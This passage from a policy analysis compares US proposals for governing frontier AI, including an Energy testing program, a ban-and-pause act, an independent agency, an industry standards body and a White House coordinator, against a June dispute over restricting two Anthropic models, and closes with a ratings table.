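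The bill has other practical problems. It authorizes no money and sets no deadline for finishing a test, so a developer might not know when it had participated enough to go ahead. It would also create more copies of model weights to protect, and the department would be testing products that its own laboratories use.

If the bill had been law on June 12, energy officials would probably have had their own classified results on both Anthropic models, because Anthropic would have had to join the program before releasing them. Those results would have been much better evidence than Lutnick seems to have relied on. But the energy secretary could not have restricted the models, and Lutnick would still have had his export powers. The bill has no appeal process, although a developer could presumably challenge a fine in court.

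The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include a new agency.

### A new department, agency or industry body

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The best argument for a separate department is that every existing one has another main job, such as promoting trade or arming the military, which may conflict with AI safety.

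*Reason* magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover systems already in use. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. If the full act had been law in June, the pause might have stopped Anthropic from building the two models, so nobody would have needed to judge them after release.

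*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes building an independent agency around CAISI that could leave most development alone. The agency would have protected funding and leaders who serve fixed, staggered terms. It would normally review a model for 30 days before release. If a serious threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to check whether it was real before ordering a temporary remedy, and 30 days to publish or file a written decision. Courts could review the result.

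In the June case, the agency would have started testing Fable 5 around May 10. When Amazon's report arrived around June 12, the agency could have compared it with its own results and reached an initial view by June 15. Rasser's remedies would range from a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow bypass to an emergency order for an acute threat. If the agency had agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was narrow, customers would probably have kept their access.

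Critics say the industry or the president would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is already captured, because a decision can depend on which chief executive has a cabinet secretary's phone number. He also proposes cooling-off periods for staff and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He is persuasive about June, but he goes too far in claiming that an agency's risk of capture would be strictly lower. A captured agency could make hundreds of bad decisions while appearing neutral, and fixed terms protect its leaders only if courts stop a president from firing them.

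A mandatory review could also slow American companies. Rasser answers that the review would run alongside tests developers already do, and that companies can plan for a scheduled month more easily than for a sudden shutdown. No bill in Congress seems to contain his full design.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on July 14, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in reviewing a version of the plan. Anthropic's chief executive preferred a body like the Federal Aviation Administration, and OpenAI's chief executive preferred an international system based on nuclear governance.

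Supporters of a FINRA-style body expect it to act faster than a government agency, use the industry's money and experts, and remain accountable through government supervision. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that other countries would trust standards shaped only by the US government and the big American developers. Her colleague Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, warns that foreign spies would target the body's secrets.

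Elham Tabassi, formerly of NIST, argues that drug regulators could rely on a mature method, the randomized trial, while an AI regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it" at the same time. Developers would also train their models to pass any test required for release, and the public would assume that a model that passed was safe. Supporters can fairly reply that a government tester would face these problems just as much.

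On June 12, the body might have had to judge a complaint by one paying member, Amazon, against another. It could have enforced its decision only through membership rules unless Congress had given it more power. Brokers can appeal FINRA's disciplinary decisions to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. An AI body would need a government supervisor to hear similar appeals.

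### A coordinator over the present agencies

The remaining approach lets each department keep its current responsibilities and puts someone in charge of coordinating them. It is closest to current practice, since the director of national intelligence already leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Its advantages are that the president can start immediately without Congress, the expertise stays where it is, and separate agencies can still catch each other's mistakes.

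The objection is that the White House was already deeply involved in June. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among officials and business leaders with access to the president. Another powerful adviser could have made that contest worse. Defenders can answer that nobody had a settled procedure to follow. A presidential directive could require a written assessment from CAISI and the NSA before any restriction and name the official who must respond to it.

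If such a directive had been in place on June 12, the coordinator could have asked the intelligence agencies whether foreign spies were exploiting the bypass, the danger Lutnick cited. The legal power would still have rested on Commerce's disputed reading of export law. Anthropic could have complained to the coordinator but would have had no right to a decision.

Congress could combine parts of these plans. For example, Energy could run the mandatory tests, Commerce could issue emergency orders based on the results, and an independent panel could hear appeals. The ratings below are judgments, and they are least certain for proposals without a detailed public text.

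| Proposal | Authority | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | None over developers | CAISI's, modestly expanded | Low; Commerce appoints the director | Much as now | Five years |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers must hire auditors but need not obey them | A much larger CAISI, plus auditors | Moderate for auditors, low for CAISI | Suited to regular audits, not emergencies | Statutory, with three years of authorized funding |
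| FRONTIER Act | Strong, including over internal use | Doubtful; the new office has no funding | Low; the secretary issues orders and controls the first appeal | Orders in a day, hearings in weeks | Statutory, but easy to starve of money |
| Energy evaluation program | Can compel testing but not fail a model | Strong, especially on nuclear risk | Mixed; the laboratories use the models | No deadline for tests | Seven years |
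| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Very strong, alongside a ban and a pause | Mostly still to be built | Low; its head would serve the president | Slow to set up | Statutory |
| Independent agency | Strong, with graded remedies | CAISI's staff, with help from the NSA and laboratories | Highest on paper | 30 days normally, 72 hours in an emergency | High if its funding is protected |
| Industry standards body | Membership rules, unless Congress adds more | Strong, drawn from developers | Weak; its members pay for it | Probably fast | Depends on its members and supervisor |
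| Coordinator | None of its own | All the agencies' | Very low | Fastest to start | Until a president changes it |
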